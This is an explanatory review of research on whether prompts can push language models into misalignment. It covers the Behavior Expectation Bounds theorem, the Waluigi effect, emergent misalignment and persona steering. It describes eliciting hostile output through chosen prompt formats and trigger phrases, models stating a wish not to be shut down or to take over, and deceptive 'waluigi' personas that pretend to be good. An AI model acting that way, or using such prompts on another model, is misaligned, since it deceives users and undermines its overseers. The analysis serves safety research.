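A few sentences from a hostile stand-in were enough to make a real chat model write disagreeable statements. But that is very different from giving dangerous instructions, and the 320 replies at each length came from only ten prompts. The experiments also labeled only the first sentence of each reply, so they don't test whether the bad behavior persists. Wolf and colleagues note that the next sentence could be good or bad, whereas the theorem needs a component that stays bad.

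### Reading α and β off the curve

The estimates of α come from the second experiment. Wolf and colleagues proved that for the prompt in Theorem 1, with n sentences,

KL(P₋ ‖ P) < log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn)).

When log 1/α is well above βn, the right-hand side is almost exactly the straight line log 1/α − βn. The authors therefore took the measured curve's height at n = 0 as log 1/α and its downward slope as β. The height would equal log 1/α exactly if P₊ gave zero probability to all text that P₋ can produce, because P(x) would then equal αP₋(x) for that text. For agreeableness, log 1/α was three times β. With log 1/α between 18 and 30, this puts β between 6 and 10, well below the 20 from the first experiment.

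They caution that these values are approximate, because the stand-in is not a true component and the bound may not be tight. They understate the problem of the bound's looseness. In the table, log 1/α is 24 and every sentence from P₋ gives exactly 8 nats of evidence.

| Sentences in prompt | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Actual divergence in the mixture (nats) | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
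| 0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 0.000000004% |
| 1 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

In this mixture, the divergence stays near 8 while the model is almost entirely P₊ and then drops sharply, rather than falling in a straight line from 24. The actual divergences add up to log 1/α, or 24, which is the maximum for a component with weight α.

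The values on a measured curve that starts at 24 and falls by 8 with each sentence add up to about 48. A stand-in with that curve could therefore be a component of weight at most e⁻⁴⁸, not e⁻²⁴, and probably less, since the measurements cover only the first eight tokens of each continuation.

The early decline also needs a different explanation. As long as P₋ has almost no weight, the divergence can fall only if P₊ moves toward the stand-in's text, for example by picking up its format. A mixture of many sources could produce the early decline if weight shifted first to sources that list opinions and later to hostile ones. But a single α and β would not describe such a model, and the slope of the curve would not measure the β in Theorem 1.

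### One model, two formats

The chat model served as P₊, the component that stays good, in the first experiment and as P, the model that turns bad, in the second. Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose line breaks for the first experiment so that the chat model would resist misalignment and could serve as P₊. The model stayed aligned in that format but became misaligned in the other, although the text in both experiments came from stand-ins trained on the same statements.

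The first experiment also shows that the chat model did not converge to the line-break stand-in. If the stand-in were a component of the chat model, each further sentence with a divergence of 20 nats would divide the stand-in's largest possible weight by 485 million, and ten such sentences would bring that weight below e⁻²⁰⁰. By this measure the chat model had practically lost the behavior, yet three sentences were enough to bring it out when turn markers were used.

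So α and β depend on the particular distribution over text, down to the separators between sentences, as well as on Llama 2 and disagreeableness. Numbers from different formats therefore can't be combined. For example, a β of 20 with a log 1/α of 18 to 30 gives a tipping point of 0.9 to 1.5 sentences, but the chat model changed its behavior at around three.

A plausible reason for the difference is that turn markers make some of the hostile statements look like the assistant's own earlier replies. With line breaks, the statements may look like a list written by someone else, which is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves.

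The format dependence gives a developer little reassurance, because the theorem concerns all possible prompts and an attacker needs only one format that works. It also means that a model that passes a test in one format may fail in another.

The prompt format also affects the earlier comparison with the original Llama 2 13B. Wolf and colleagues used line breaks for that model because the turn markers have no special meaning for it. They used five prompts, with 16 replies after each sentence, and most replies were either negative or irrelevant. The chat model's β was about five times as large, but it was measured with turn markers. When both models were given line breaks, the original model quickly began behaving badly while the chat model resisted, which counts against the conjecture that human feedback makes bad behavior easier to reach.

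### A stand-in for a component that isn't there

Fine-tuning can produce a badly behaved model whether or not the original contains a badly behaved component. The model in the earlier example ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time. Someone could fine-tune it to write bad sentences 90% of the time. The resulting model would score −0.8 after any text and so look like an ideal P₋, but the original would still have no persistent component of useful weight.

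Estimating α from the divergence would give a badly wrong answer here. The stand-in's text gives a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.99) = 3.8 nats per sentence, which would suggest a component with a weight of about 2%. The mistake would be visible in the rest of the curve, because the divergence would stay at 3.8 however long the prompt became. The falling curve for Llama 2 is therefore evidence that the chat model adapts to this text, but a model that merely imitates recent text would also produce one.

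Fine-tuning does not guarantee that the stand-in has a useful weight in the original model. That weight can be no larger than the smallest value of P(x)/P₋(x), which can shrink toward zero because small changes to the probability of each sentence multiply over a long text.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the stand-in should resemble the true component if the original training data included text similar to the fine-tuning statements. This is reasonable for hostile text in general, but less convincing for long runs of short self-descriptions, which are probably rare outside datasets like this one.

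### From clusters to components

Wolf and colleagues also looked for the two components inside the model. A language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before computing the probabilities of the next token. For 100 behaviors, they trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative statements using their representations at the last token. Its average accuracy was 95.2% in the 7B LLaMA model and 95.6% in the 13B model. They again used the statements without the yes-or-no question, which might have created clusters of its own.

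High accuracy shows that the model represents the two kinds of statement differently. A model that reliably refuses to join in with hostile text must also represent them differently, so the clusters are consistent with a robust model as well as a vulnerable one.

To get from clusters to a mixture, Wolf and colleagues write a representation as a negative part plus a remainder, which they call positive. The model's last layer is linear, so each token's score is also a sum, a + b, where b comes from the negative part. The token's probability is then proportional to e^(a+b). They expand this exponential as an infinite series and assign the terms that contain only b to P₋ and the rest to P₊. They argue that, under some further conditions, P₋ contributes substantially to the probabilities of bad tokens.

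Adding scores multiplies probabilities, since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, but a mixture adds them. Splitting the series gives a sum, but the terms with only b add up to e^b − 1, which is negative whenever b is negative, and a component can't give a token a negative probability.

The split is also arbitrary. If a token has a = 1 and b = 2, the b terms make up (e² − 1)/e³, or 32%, of its probability. If we lower a by 1 and raise b by 1 for every token, the model's probabilities don't change, but the b terms' share for this token rises to 95%.

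Even a valid split would apply only to the next token, whereas the theorem needs a mixture over whole texts.

### Later work with stand-ins and newer models

Stand-ins have proved useful for choosing prompts. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) took the mixture idea from Wolf and colleagues and fine-tuned a stand-in for each of 99 personas from the same dataset. They scored each statement by the log of the ratio of its probability under the stand-in to its probability under the original model, and put the three highest-scoring statements in the prompt as examples.

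With these examples, Llama 2 7B chat gave the persona's answer to 88.1% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 79.7% for randomly chosen examples and 65.5% for none. Two other models, Vicuna and GPT-J, also did better with the selected examples than with random ones. These results support the idea that likelihood ratios indicate which text will shift a model, even if the stand-in isn't a true component. Llama 2 also reached 84.6% with examples chosen for their similarity to the question, so the ratio isn't the only thing that matters.

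The closest test on newer models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) is the set of persona experiments described earlier, in which Bigelow and colleagues used no stand-in. They used the same dataset and gave the example answers as the assistant's earlier turns. Their fitted curves also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values. This is better evidence for a predictable tipping point than the Llama 2 curves, but it concerns yes-or-no answers, not text the model writes freely.

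Estimating a prior from behavior is imprecise even when the true components are known. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five sources of equal weight and estimated the weights from how the models responded to examples. The estimates were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples brought them closer to equal, although the true weights had not changed.

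## The Waluigi effect and how it differs from the theorem

The idea that a language model blends several personas is older than BEB. Wolf and colleagues credit it to *Language Models as Agent Models* by Andreas (2022) and to Cleo Nardo's essay of March 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo's essay also claims that a chatbot built to be good tends to turn into its opposite as a conversation goes on. This claim sounds much like Theorem 1, but the mathematics of mixtures supports the theorem and mostly counts against Nardo's claim.

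### One model, many speakers

Text on the internet comes from many people who disagree with one another, so a model that predicts it well has to infer from the text so far what kind of person is writing. In 2022, Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, called such models simulators and the characters in their text simulacra. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself is honest or hostile, because it can write as either kind of character, and the prompt narrows down which characters could be speaking.

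Nardo's account is nearly the mixture formula, and its components are all the processes that could have produced a text. Nardo concludes that a prompt gets a task done by ruling out the processes that wouldn't do it, so every one of those processes must be unlikely to produce the prompt.

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its one author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third.

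The network had also learned to represent the author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it generated propositions of that type 89% of the time. So although the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, it could generate text that mostly matched one author's beliefs.

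### Nardo's argument

Nardo defines the Waluigi effect this way: training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the rival of the hero Luigi. In the essay's main example, a prompt introduces a character called Bob who says he hates croissants. That text fits both a Bob who does hate them (a "luigi") and a Bob who secretly loves them but lives under a regime that forbids them (a "waluigi").

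Part of the reasoning is that text prescribing or describing a behavior often appears alongside the opposite behavior. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people on the forum discuss them. Stories also tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits, so a reader who has met the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* might expect a villain who is cruel to dogs, like Cruella de Vil.

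Nardo also argues that describing a character takes a lot of information, mostly to specify the traits that matter, such as politeness or honesty, but that reversing those traits takes very little more. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the luigi and five more to specify the waluigi, and that prior weights halve with every bit. Their weights start at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If some text then rules out every other character but fits these two equally well, the luigi ends up with 32/33 of the weight and the waluigi with 1/33. In BEB's terms, log 1/α for the waluigi has fallen from 73 nats to 3.5.

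This would be a large effect, but it depends on text that fits both characters equally well. Such text leaves the waluigi 32 times less likely than the luigi, as it was before. Examples of good behavior are evidence against an openly bad character and would lower its weight further, so only a waluigi that pretends to be the luigi can keep its share.

Pretending is also central to Nardo's second claim, that conversations tend to collapse into the waluigi. The argument has four premises:

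- The chatbot starts as a mixture of a luigi and a waluigi that is pretending.
- Some behavior is likely for the waluigi but very unlikely for the luigi, such as declaring a love of croissants. The mixture therefore has some chance of producing it at every step.
- Once this happens, the luigi loses its weight for good.
- Nothing is likely for the luigi but very unlikely for the waluigi, because the waluigi is copying the luigi.

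Nardo infers that waluigis are "attractor states" and that a long enough conversation will end in one. A single line can be enough to trigger the collapse into a waluigi.

The evidence for this came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had recently been rude to users in widely shared conversations. Nardo observed that in these examples it switched from polite to rude but never back. The argument predicts this, but people are also more likely to share a conversation that goes wrong than one that stays polite. One commenter, who had never seen such a switch, suspected that the quick switches were cherry-picked. Another thought that a user could bring the polite character back by congratulating Sydney on fooling its creators.

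### Ten A's in a row

Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* soon found a mistake in the argument. One pointed out that a small chance of collapse at every step doesn't guarantee an eventual collapse if the chance keeps shrinking, and that each step without a collapse is evidence for the luigi. Another gave an example simple enough to work out in full.

Luigi always says A, and Waluigi says A or B with equal probability. Each starts with half the weight. Luigi is twice as likely as Waluigi to say A, so every A doubles the odds on Luigi, but a single B rules him out.

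| A's so far (no B) | Chance of getting this far | Weight of Waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/2 | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 1/3 | 17% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1/5 | 10% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 1/33 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 1/1025 | 0.05% |

The chance of seeing no B so far levels off at one half. A model that mixes the two characters therefore outputs B at some point half the time, and otherwise outputs A forever. This is the same as tossing a fair coin at the start to choose Luigi or Waluigi and keeping that choice.

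The argument goes wrong at the fourth premise. A long run of A's is likely for Luigi and very unlikely for Waluigi, even though no single letter is. Nardo linked the premise to the asymmetry of the KL divergence, and the asymmetry is real. Text from Luigi gives log 2 = 0.69 nats per letter in his favor, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite because Luigi never says B. So a single B is conclusive evidence for Waluigi, while evidence for Luigi builds up slowly. But it builds up in every conversation without a B, and on average this exactly balances the sudden jumps toward Waluigi. After ten letters, Waluigi has a weight of 1 with probability 1023/2048 and 1/1025 with probability 1025/2048, which averages to exactly one half.

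### Why the average weight stays at α

The balance holds for any mixture that writes its own text. Let w₋(s) be the weight of P₋ after a text s. By Bayes' rule, the next sentence s′ changes it to

w₋(s) · P₋(s′ | s)/P(s′ | s).

When the model itself writes the next sentence, s′ has probability P(s′ | s). Averaging over the possible sentences therefore gives

Σ P(s′ | s) · w₋(s) · P₋(s′ | s)/P(s′ | s) = w₋(s) · Σ P₋(s′ | s) = w₋(s),

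because the probabilities under P₋ add up to 1. Individual sentences move the weight up or down, but on average it stays where it was. Before any text it is α, so its average over all texts of a given length is also α.

This also limits how often a large weight can occur. Suppose we stop each text as soon as the weight of P₋ reaches some level c, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The average weight over the stopped texts is still α. A fraction q of them have a weight of at least c, and no weight is negative, so qc can't exceed α, and hence

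q ≤ α/c.

In the running example, α is about 2 in a billion. The chance that the model's own output ever raises the weight of P₋ to one half is then at most 1 in 243 million, even if the model writes forever.

Nardo is right that such a mixture tends to settle on one character. If the two characters' text stays distinguishable, the weight of P₋ eventually approaches 0 or 1. But it approaches 1 only with probability α, so a chatbot that starts out 99% luigi ends up as a luigi 99% of the time.

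Andreas's encyclopedia is a small test with a real network. The authors who believe everything play the role of the waluigi. No proposition can rule them out, while a single proposition from outside the first set rules out the first kind of author. If this asymmetry alone caused collapse, many more than a third of the network's articles should have fitted only the authors who believe everything, but just 36% did. Even that small excess may come from occasional mistakes, since one mistaken proposition is enough to move an article into this group. The articles were only ten propositions long, though, and such mistakes would add up in longer ones.

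Another commenter raised a more basic problem by asking why the mixture should include a character who will "behave like luigi (forever)" at all. If every good character has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad at each reply and never turns back, only 37% are still good after 1,000 replies, and eventually none are. This doesn't contradict the result about averages, because the characters who would eventually turn bad had all the weight in the mixture from the start.

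So the collapse claim is true if no character stays good and bad characters never reform, but neither condition is obviously met. Several commenters pointed out that fiction often has villains who turn good and good characters who only pretend to be bad. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight, and that they would still be deceptive and reveal forbidden information. If bad characters do reform, the result can resemble the model described earlier that switches between a good and a bad state. That model turns bad repeatedly, but only 1% of its sentences are bad in the long run.

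### What a limited context forgets

The calculations so far assume that the model takes the whole text into account. When a text is longer than a real model's context window, the software has to drop part of it, usually the oldest. A commenter showed that the collapse claim can still hold when this happens.

Suppose the model's context holds only the last ten letters, and that Waluigi says only B after his first B. After ten A's, the weight of Waluigi is 1/1025. It can't fall further, because each new A pushes an old one out of the context. Each letter then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, so a B is certain to come eventually, after about 2,050 more letters on average. After that, the context always contains a B, and the model never returns to Luigi.

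How much forgetting matters depends on the length of the context and on how well Waluigi pretends. With a context of 100 letters instead of ten, the first B takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ letters on average, so in practice it never comes. But if Waluigi slips only once in 1,000 letters, even a full context of 1,000 A's leaves him with 27% of the weight, and the first B comes after about 3,700 more letters on average. Forgetting matters most for a character whose slips are so rare that a full context contains little evidence against it.

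A developer can slow the process by keeping an opening text permanently in the model's context. If that text favors Luigi by 1,000 to 1, the wait in the ten-letter example becomes about 1,000 times longer. The wait still ends in a B unless the text rules out Waluigi completely.

The jump to Waluigi is irreversible in these examples only because Luigi never says B. In the original example, where Waluigi keeps mixing A's and B's, suppose Luigi says B once in 1,000 letters. One B then favors Waluigi by 500 to 1, and nine A's cancel it. Language models give every string some probability, so a model that is mostly a luigi can recover from one bad line if polite text follows it.

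In the discussion under the essay, Nardo agreed that the commenters might be right about the mathematics and wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". This left the weaker claim that the weight of the luigis grows slowly and reversibly, while the weight of the waluigis can jump to 100% in one token and stay there.

Later that month, Nardo returned to the subject in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which treats a model with a limited context as a system that moves from one page of text to the next. At each step the model adds a token at the end of the page and drops one from the beginning. Nardo then describes a toy model much like the commenter's. It has a "friendly" and an "unfriendly" token, and every starting page leads to a page of unfriendly tokens in the long run.

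But Nardo adds that waluigis are not the only states in which a model can get stuck, or the most likely ones. A model can also repeat "the dog and the dog and" without end, because each new page looks like an earlier one. The toy model leaves out such states, so it can't show that a real chatbot left running would end up hostile rather than repetitive.

### What human feedback can't see

Nardo also argues that RLHF can't remove waluigis and may make them more common. Human raters score what the chatbot says, and a waluigi that pretends well enough says the same things as the luigi.

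Part of this follows from the formula for ideal training given at the start. If two characters write the same text during training, they earn the same reward, so their relative weights stay the same. One commenter summed up the argument with three characters of equal weight: Luigi, Waluigi, who pretends to be good, and Bowser, who is openly bad. Training removes Bowser, which raises the shares of Luigi and Waluigi from a third to a half each, but Waluigi's weight relative to Luigi's doesn't change.

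But this argument works for any hidden behavior. A commenter imagined a character that acts like Luigi for a while and then rants about toaster ovens. Raters would give this character top scores too, yet nobody expects RLHF to produce it. Good ratings could only reinforce such a character if it contributed to the text the raters saw. The argument therefore shows that RLHF can fail to remove a pretender that already has some weight, but not that RLHF favors pretenders over honest characters.

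As evidence, Nardo cites Perez and colleagues, whose dataset Wolf and colleagues later used. Perez and colleagues found that as models got larger and went through more RLHF, they more often stated a preference not to be shut down, among other worrying things. This is a reason for concern about RLHF, but such statements are not the opposite of a trait that the developers had trained for. Sydney, the Bing chatbot, is no better as evidence. A commenter noted a popular rumor that it had received little or no RLHF, in which case RLHF can't have caused its rudeness.

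### Someone has to choose the text

Theorem 1 and the collapse claim start from the same mixture but differ in who writes the text. In the theorem, someone selects a prompt as evidence for P₋, and in the running example five such sentences raise the weight of P₋ to 99.3%. The model could write the same five sentences itself, but the chance that its own text ever raises the weight that high is at most 1 in 482 million.

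A conversation with a real user falls in between. The user's messages don't come from the model's distribution, so the average weight no longer has to stay at α. A user who argues with a chatbot or tries to provoke it may supply evidence for P₋ without meaning to. Sydney's rude turns could have come about this way, even if the model itself had no tendency to collapse.

The theorem also treats good and bad behavior alike. If we reverse the sign of the behavior score, the same proof shows that the right prompt can make a persistently good component with positive weight dominate the model's output. Nardo's argument depends on an asymmetry between good and bad characters, whereas the proof of Theorem 1 uses only likelihood ratios.

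A waluigi that pretends to be a luigi also falls outside the theorem as Wolf and colleagues state it. Definition 5 requires P₋ to score γ or worse after every prompt, but the waluigi scores well until something triggers its bad behavior. Definition 2 also requires P₋ to be distinguishable from P₊ from the first sentence onward, but a waluigi that pretends perfectly writes exactly what the luigi would write.

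The theorem can still apply once the waluigi stops pretending. Suppose a certain phrase makes it drop its act for good, and that the phrase is equally likely under P₋ and P₊, so it doesn't change the weights. After the phrase, the waluigi behaves badly whatever comes next and writes text that the luigi wouldn't, so Theorem 1 applies to everything that follows. In the running example, the phrase plus five hostile sentences would misalign the model. If the waluigi already had half the weight, as in the Bowser example, the phrase alone would make half of the replies bad.

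Nardo moved toward this version in the comments, suggesting that training has already eliminated the waluigis that slip often and that each remaining one turns bad only after a different phrase. This makes them harder to find, but it also weakens the claim about drift. The model will hardly ever write by chance a phrase that nobody would think of typing, so an attacker would have to know or guess it.

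The theorem also takes α as given. P₋ can be any persistently bad component, including one that came straight from the training data and is unrelated to the trait the developers wanted. The proof does not imply that training a model to be polite creates a rude counterpart or gives an existing one more weight. If Nardo's argument about descriptions were right, it would add a reason to expect that α is not tiny for the opposite of a trained trait, which the theorem does not provide. Only experiments can settle that. One commenter proposed a suitable experiment, in which Nardo would register predictions in advance and then test models blind, before and after fine-tuning.

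## Do real models update like a mixture of personas?

Andreas's network behaved like a mixture of three kinds of author because its training data came from all three in equal shares. Nobody knows the true components of a chat model, but researchers can test whether it contains something like separate personas and whether a prompt shifts weight between them as Bayes' rule requires. They have found much that looks like personas, though mostly as directions along which behavior varies rather than as separate personas. The updating is close to Bayes' rule in some tests and clearly departs from it in others.

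### Bad characters from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broadly bad behavior emergent misalignment.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating each training example as evidence about the character who would write it. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant. Training on such code therefore makes malicious characters more likely, and those characters behave badly in other situations too.

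This account also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all answers, and an honest one does so by accident in 1 of every 100. An unrequested hole then gives log 50 ≈ 3.9 nats of evidence for malice. If the user asks for the hole, both programmers supply it, so the answer gives almost no evidence.

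The reasoning is the same as in BEB, with training examples in place of a prompt. As with the stand-ins for Llama 2, though, a bad character that appears after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model had a matching component.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misbehavior varied across test questions, and that the model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the fine-tuning seems to build on something already in the model, which might or might not be one of the mixture's components.

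### Features and vectors

OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the feature that most strongly steered the model toward misalignment activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Among jailbreak prompts, it activated most on those that try to change the assistant's character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

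Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

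This is good support for Wolf and colleagues' suggestion that bad behavior comes from identifiable parts of the training text. But a feature can be active to any degree, and it can change from active to inactive between one line of a novel and the next. The prior weight α is instead a share of whole texts, which neither study measures.

Persona vectors are even more clearly directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, describes making one by averaging the model's activations over responses that show a trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025 for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all shift a model along them, which suggests that prompting and training act on the same internal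 quantity. But subtracting two averages gives a direction for any two groups of responses, including long and short ones, so a trait can have a vector without being a component of a mixture.

*PERSONA* (2026) provides evidence that some of these directions can adjust a personality trait by degrees. The study multiplied personality vectors by factors from −1 to 2, added them to a model's activations and gave the model a standard personality questionnaire. For most traits, the score rose almost linearly with the factor, with correlations above 0.9.

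However, average scores alone can't distinguish a dial from a mixture. A dial that makes each answer hostile half the time, like the earlier model that ignores its prompt, gives the same average as an even mixture of an always-hostile persona and a never-hostile one. Theorem 1 requires a mixture, and we need data on whole conversations to tell the two apart.

### The Assistant as a selected persona

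Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who in 2025 found an "Assistant Axis" in the activations of several models. The Assistant sits at one end, near helpful professionals, and emotional conversations can move a model away from that end. The axis is present even before chat training. It is also a direction, but it fits the idea of a default persona that a conversation can displace.

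The strictest version of the proposal, that fine-tuning works like conditioning, would help BEB a great deal. Each training example would reweight the characters already in the model, and a bad character would keep a positive weight unless it had zero probability of producing some training example.

Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will flip a coin, then ask a harmless probability question if it lands heads or request a dangerous program if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the more pleasant task, while the pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two sides about equal chances. A model that only predicted what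 a user would write next should also treat the coin as fair. So we can't simply take the weights of a chat model's components from its training text.

A model could also change personas partway through a text. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that simulates Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice except on that subject, where it switches to Bob. Neither character lies, and Bob's answers don't help predict who will answer next. This is like drawing a new coin from the bag before certain tosses, so the evidence in a prompt counts for much less.

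An appendix to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports the measurement closest to what the theorem requires. The researchers took text that a model had written in one of three roles and measured how unlikely each token was under the same model, given either the matching role prompt or an ordinary prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the opening tokens were much less likely, but over several dozen tokens the average gap between the two prompts shrank. The researchers offer a Bayesian interpretation, which they call speculative, in which weight moves from the Assistant to the role as evidence accumulates.

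The log 1/α bound makes that reading testable. If the role is a component with weight α under the ordinary prompt, the total extra surprise on its text can't exceed log 1/α on average, however long the text is. But the researchers plotted a running average, which can fall to zero even while the total grows without limit. If the first few tokens carry 20 nats of extra surprise and later tokens carry none, the average is 0.5 after 40 tokens and 0.05 after 400. If token t carries 1/√t nats, the average also falls, from about 0.3 to 0.1, but the total keeps growing, so no positive α is possible. Plotting the running total would show which case is closer to the truth.

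### Networks trained on known mixtures

Researchers who build the mixture themselves can compare a network's updating with the correct answer. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from three sources, such as three loaded dice. The network's internal state was close to a weighted average of three vectors, one for each source, and the weights closely followed the true posterior as the sequence grew. When the researchers replaced these weights with random ones, the network's predictions moved toward the corresponding blend of sources. For dice, the KL divergence from that blend fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

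Here the vectors do act as weighted components, so finding directions inside a model doesn't rule out a mixture. But when the training data also included many rare sources, the networks gained a second ability. They could handle unfamiliar dice by using the statistics of the sequence so far, such as how often each face had come up. This ability relied on a separate part of the internal state. Disabling either part badly damaged the ability that relied on it and largely spared the other.

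A chat model that continues a run of hostile messages may likewise be copying the statistics of its prompt without retrieving a hostile persona.

### Forecasts that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test for large models whose components nobody knows. Suppose a model is given 50 tosses of a coin and predicts a 60% chance of heads on the next one. It then generates tosses 51 to 99 itself. These add no information about the coin, so the model's forecast for toss 100, averaged over many runs, should still be 60%. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian forecaster has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

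Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 new tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in that test except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on made-up patient records. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

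They chose short runs partly because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each toss will lose track in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found in *From Drift to Coherence* that the drift can be temporary. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the shift disappeared when the list started with five answers that the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

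The test also requires more than BEB does, because it assumes that every component has the same chances at every position, like a coin. The model that switches between a good and a bad state fails the test. After a good sentence, its next sentence has a 0.05% chance of being bad, but a sentence far in the future has a 1% chance. Yet this model is a consistent distribution over texts. In a mixture, only the *weight* of each component must stay constant on average while the model writes. The forecasts can drift as much as the components do, for example if P₋ consists of arguments that get angrier.

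Falck and colleagues showed that these models are poor Bayesian forecasters of coin tosses, but not that the models lack weighted components.

### Examples and steering on one scale

In the persona experiments described earlier, which used up to 128 examples, Bigelow and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B toward or away from each persona at 33 different strengths. They found that one formula could describe the effects of both examples and steering:

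log-odds of answering in character = b + a·m + c·N^(1−η)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, c and η are fitted constants. Steering acts like a change in the prior, and examples act like evidence, with each new one counting for less. The table uses made-up values of b = −5, c = 1 and η = 0.5, with steering that adds 2 nats.

| Examples in prompt | In-character answers, no steering | In-character answers, with steering |
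|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 50% | 88% |
| 49 | 88% | 98% |

The steering barely changes the model's answers without examples, but it cuts the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 25 to 9. Real models showed this kind of interaction between steering and examples. The formula predicted held-out data about as well for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (correlation 0.98), which took on a persona after only a few examples.

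The formula fits averages better than individual responses, and it doesn't hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers toward 50% regardless of the examples. It also doesn't require separate personas. Bigelow and colleagues derive the steering term by assuming that a persona is a direction and that the chance of an in-character answer is an S-shaped function of the position along it. A single trait that varies continuously would give the same curve. The experiments therefore support adding up evidence in log-odds, but they don't show what the evidence is about.

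Yan and colleagues used the same kind of persona data to study the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, which they described as a blend of three persona vectors. As the prompt grew from zero to 128 statements by one persona, that persona's share of the blend rose from 1/3 to 0.95. The method divides the whole blend among the three chosen personas, so the starting share of 1/3 doesn't mean the persona had that prior weight in the model. The researchers call the result qualitative because there is no true posterior to compare it with.

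### When models calculate probabilities

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well if they can reason or run code before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, prior probabilities and experimental results, and asked for the posterior. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B, did badly when they had to answer immediately. The three that could reason first came close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but came close to the correct posterior when it could.

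This tests what models can calculate and write down, not how a prompt changes their behavior. A model could compute the correct posterior over proteins even if hostile examples changed its behavior in a non-Bayesian way. A model that was an exact mixture of personas would also get the protein question wrong if those personas were bad at statistics.

### What a failed test means for the theorem

No experiment could show a mixture's weights moving in any way other than Bayes' rule, because the rule follows directly from the mixture formula.

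Xie and colleagues' explanation of in-context learning is easier to challenge than BEB because it relies on Bayesian inference, while BEB requires only components that satisfy its conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result holds under specific assumptions and doesn't prove that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language lead to Bayesian inference.

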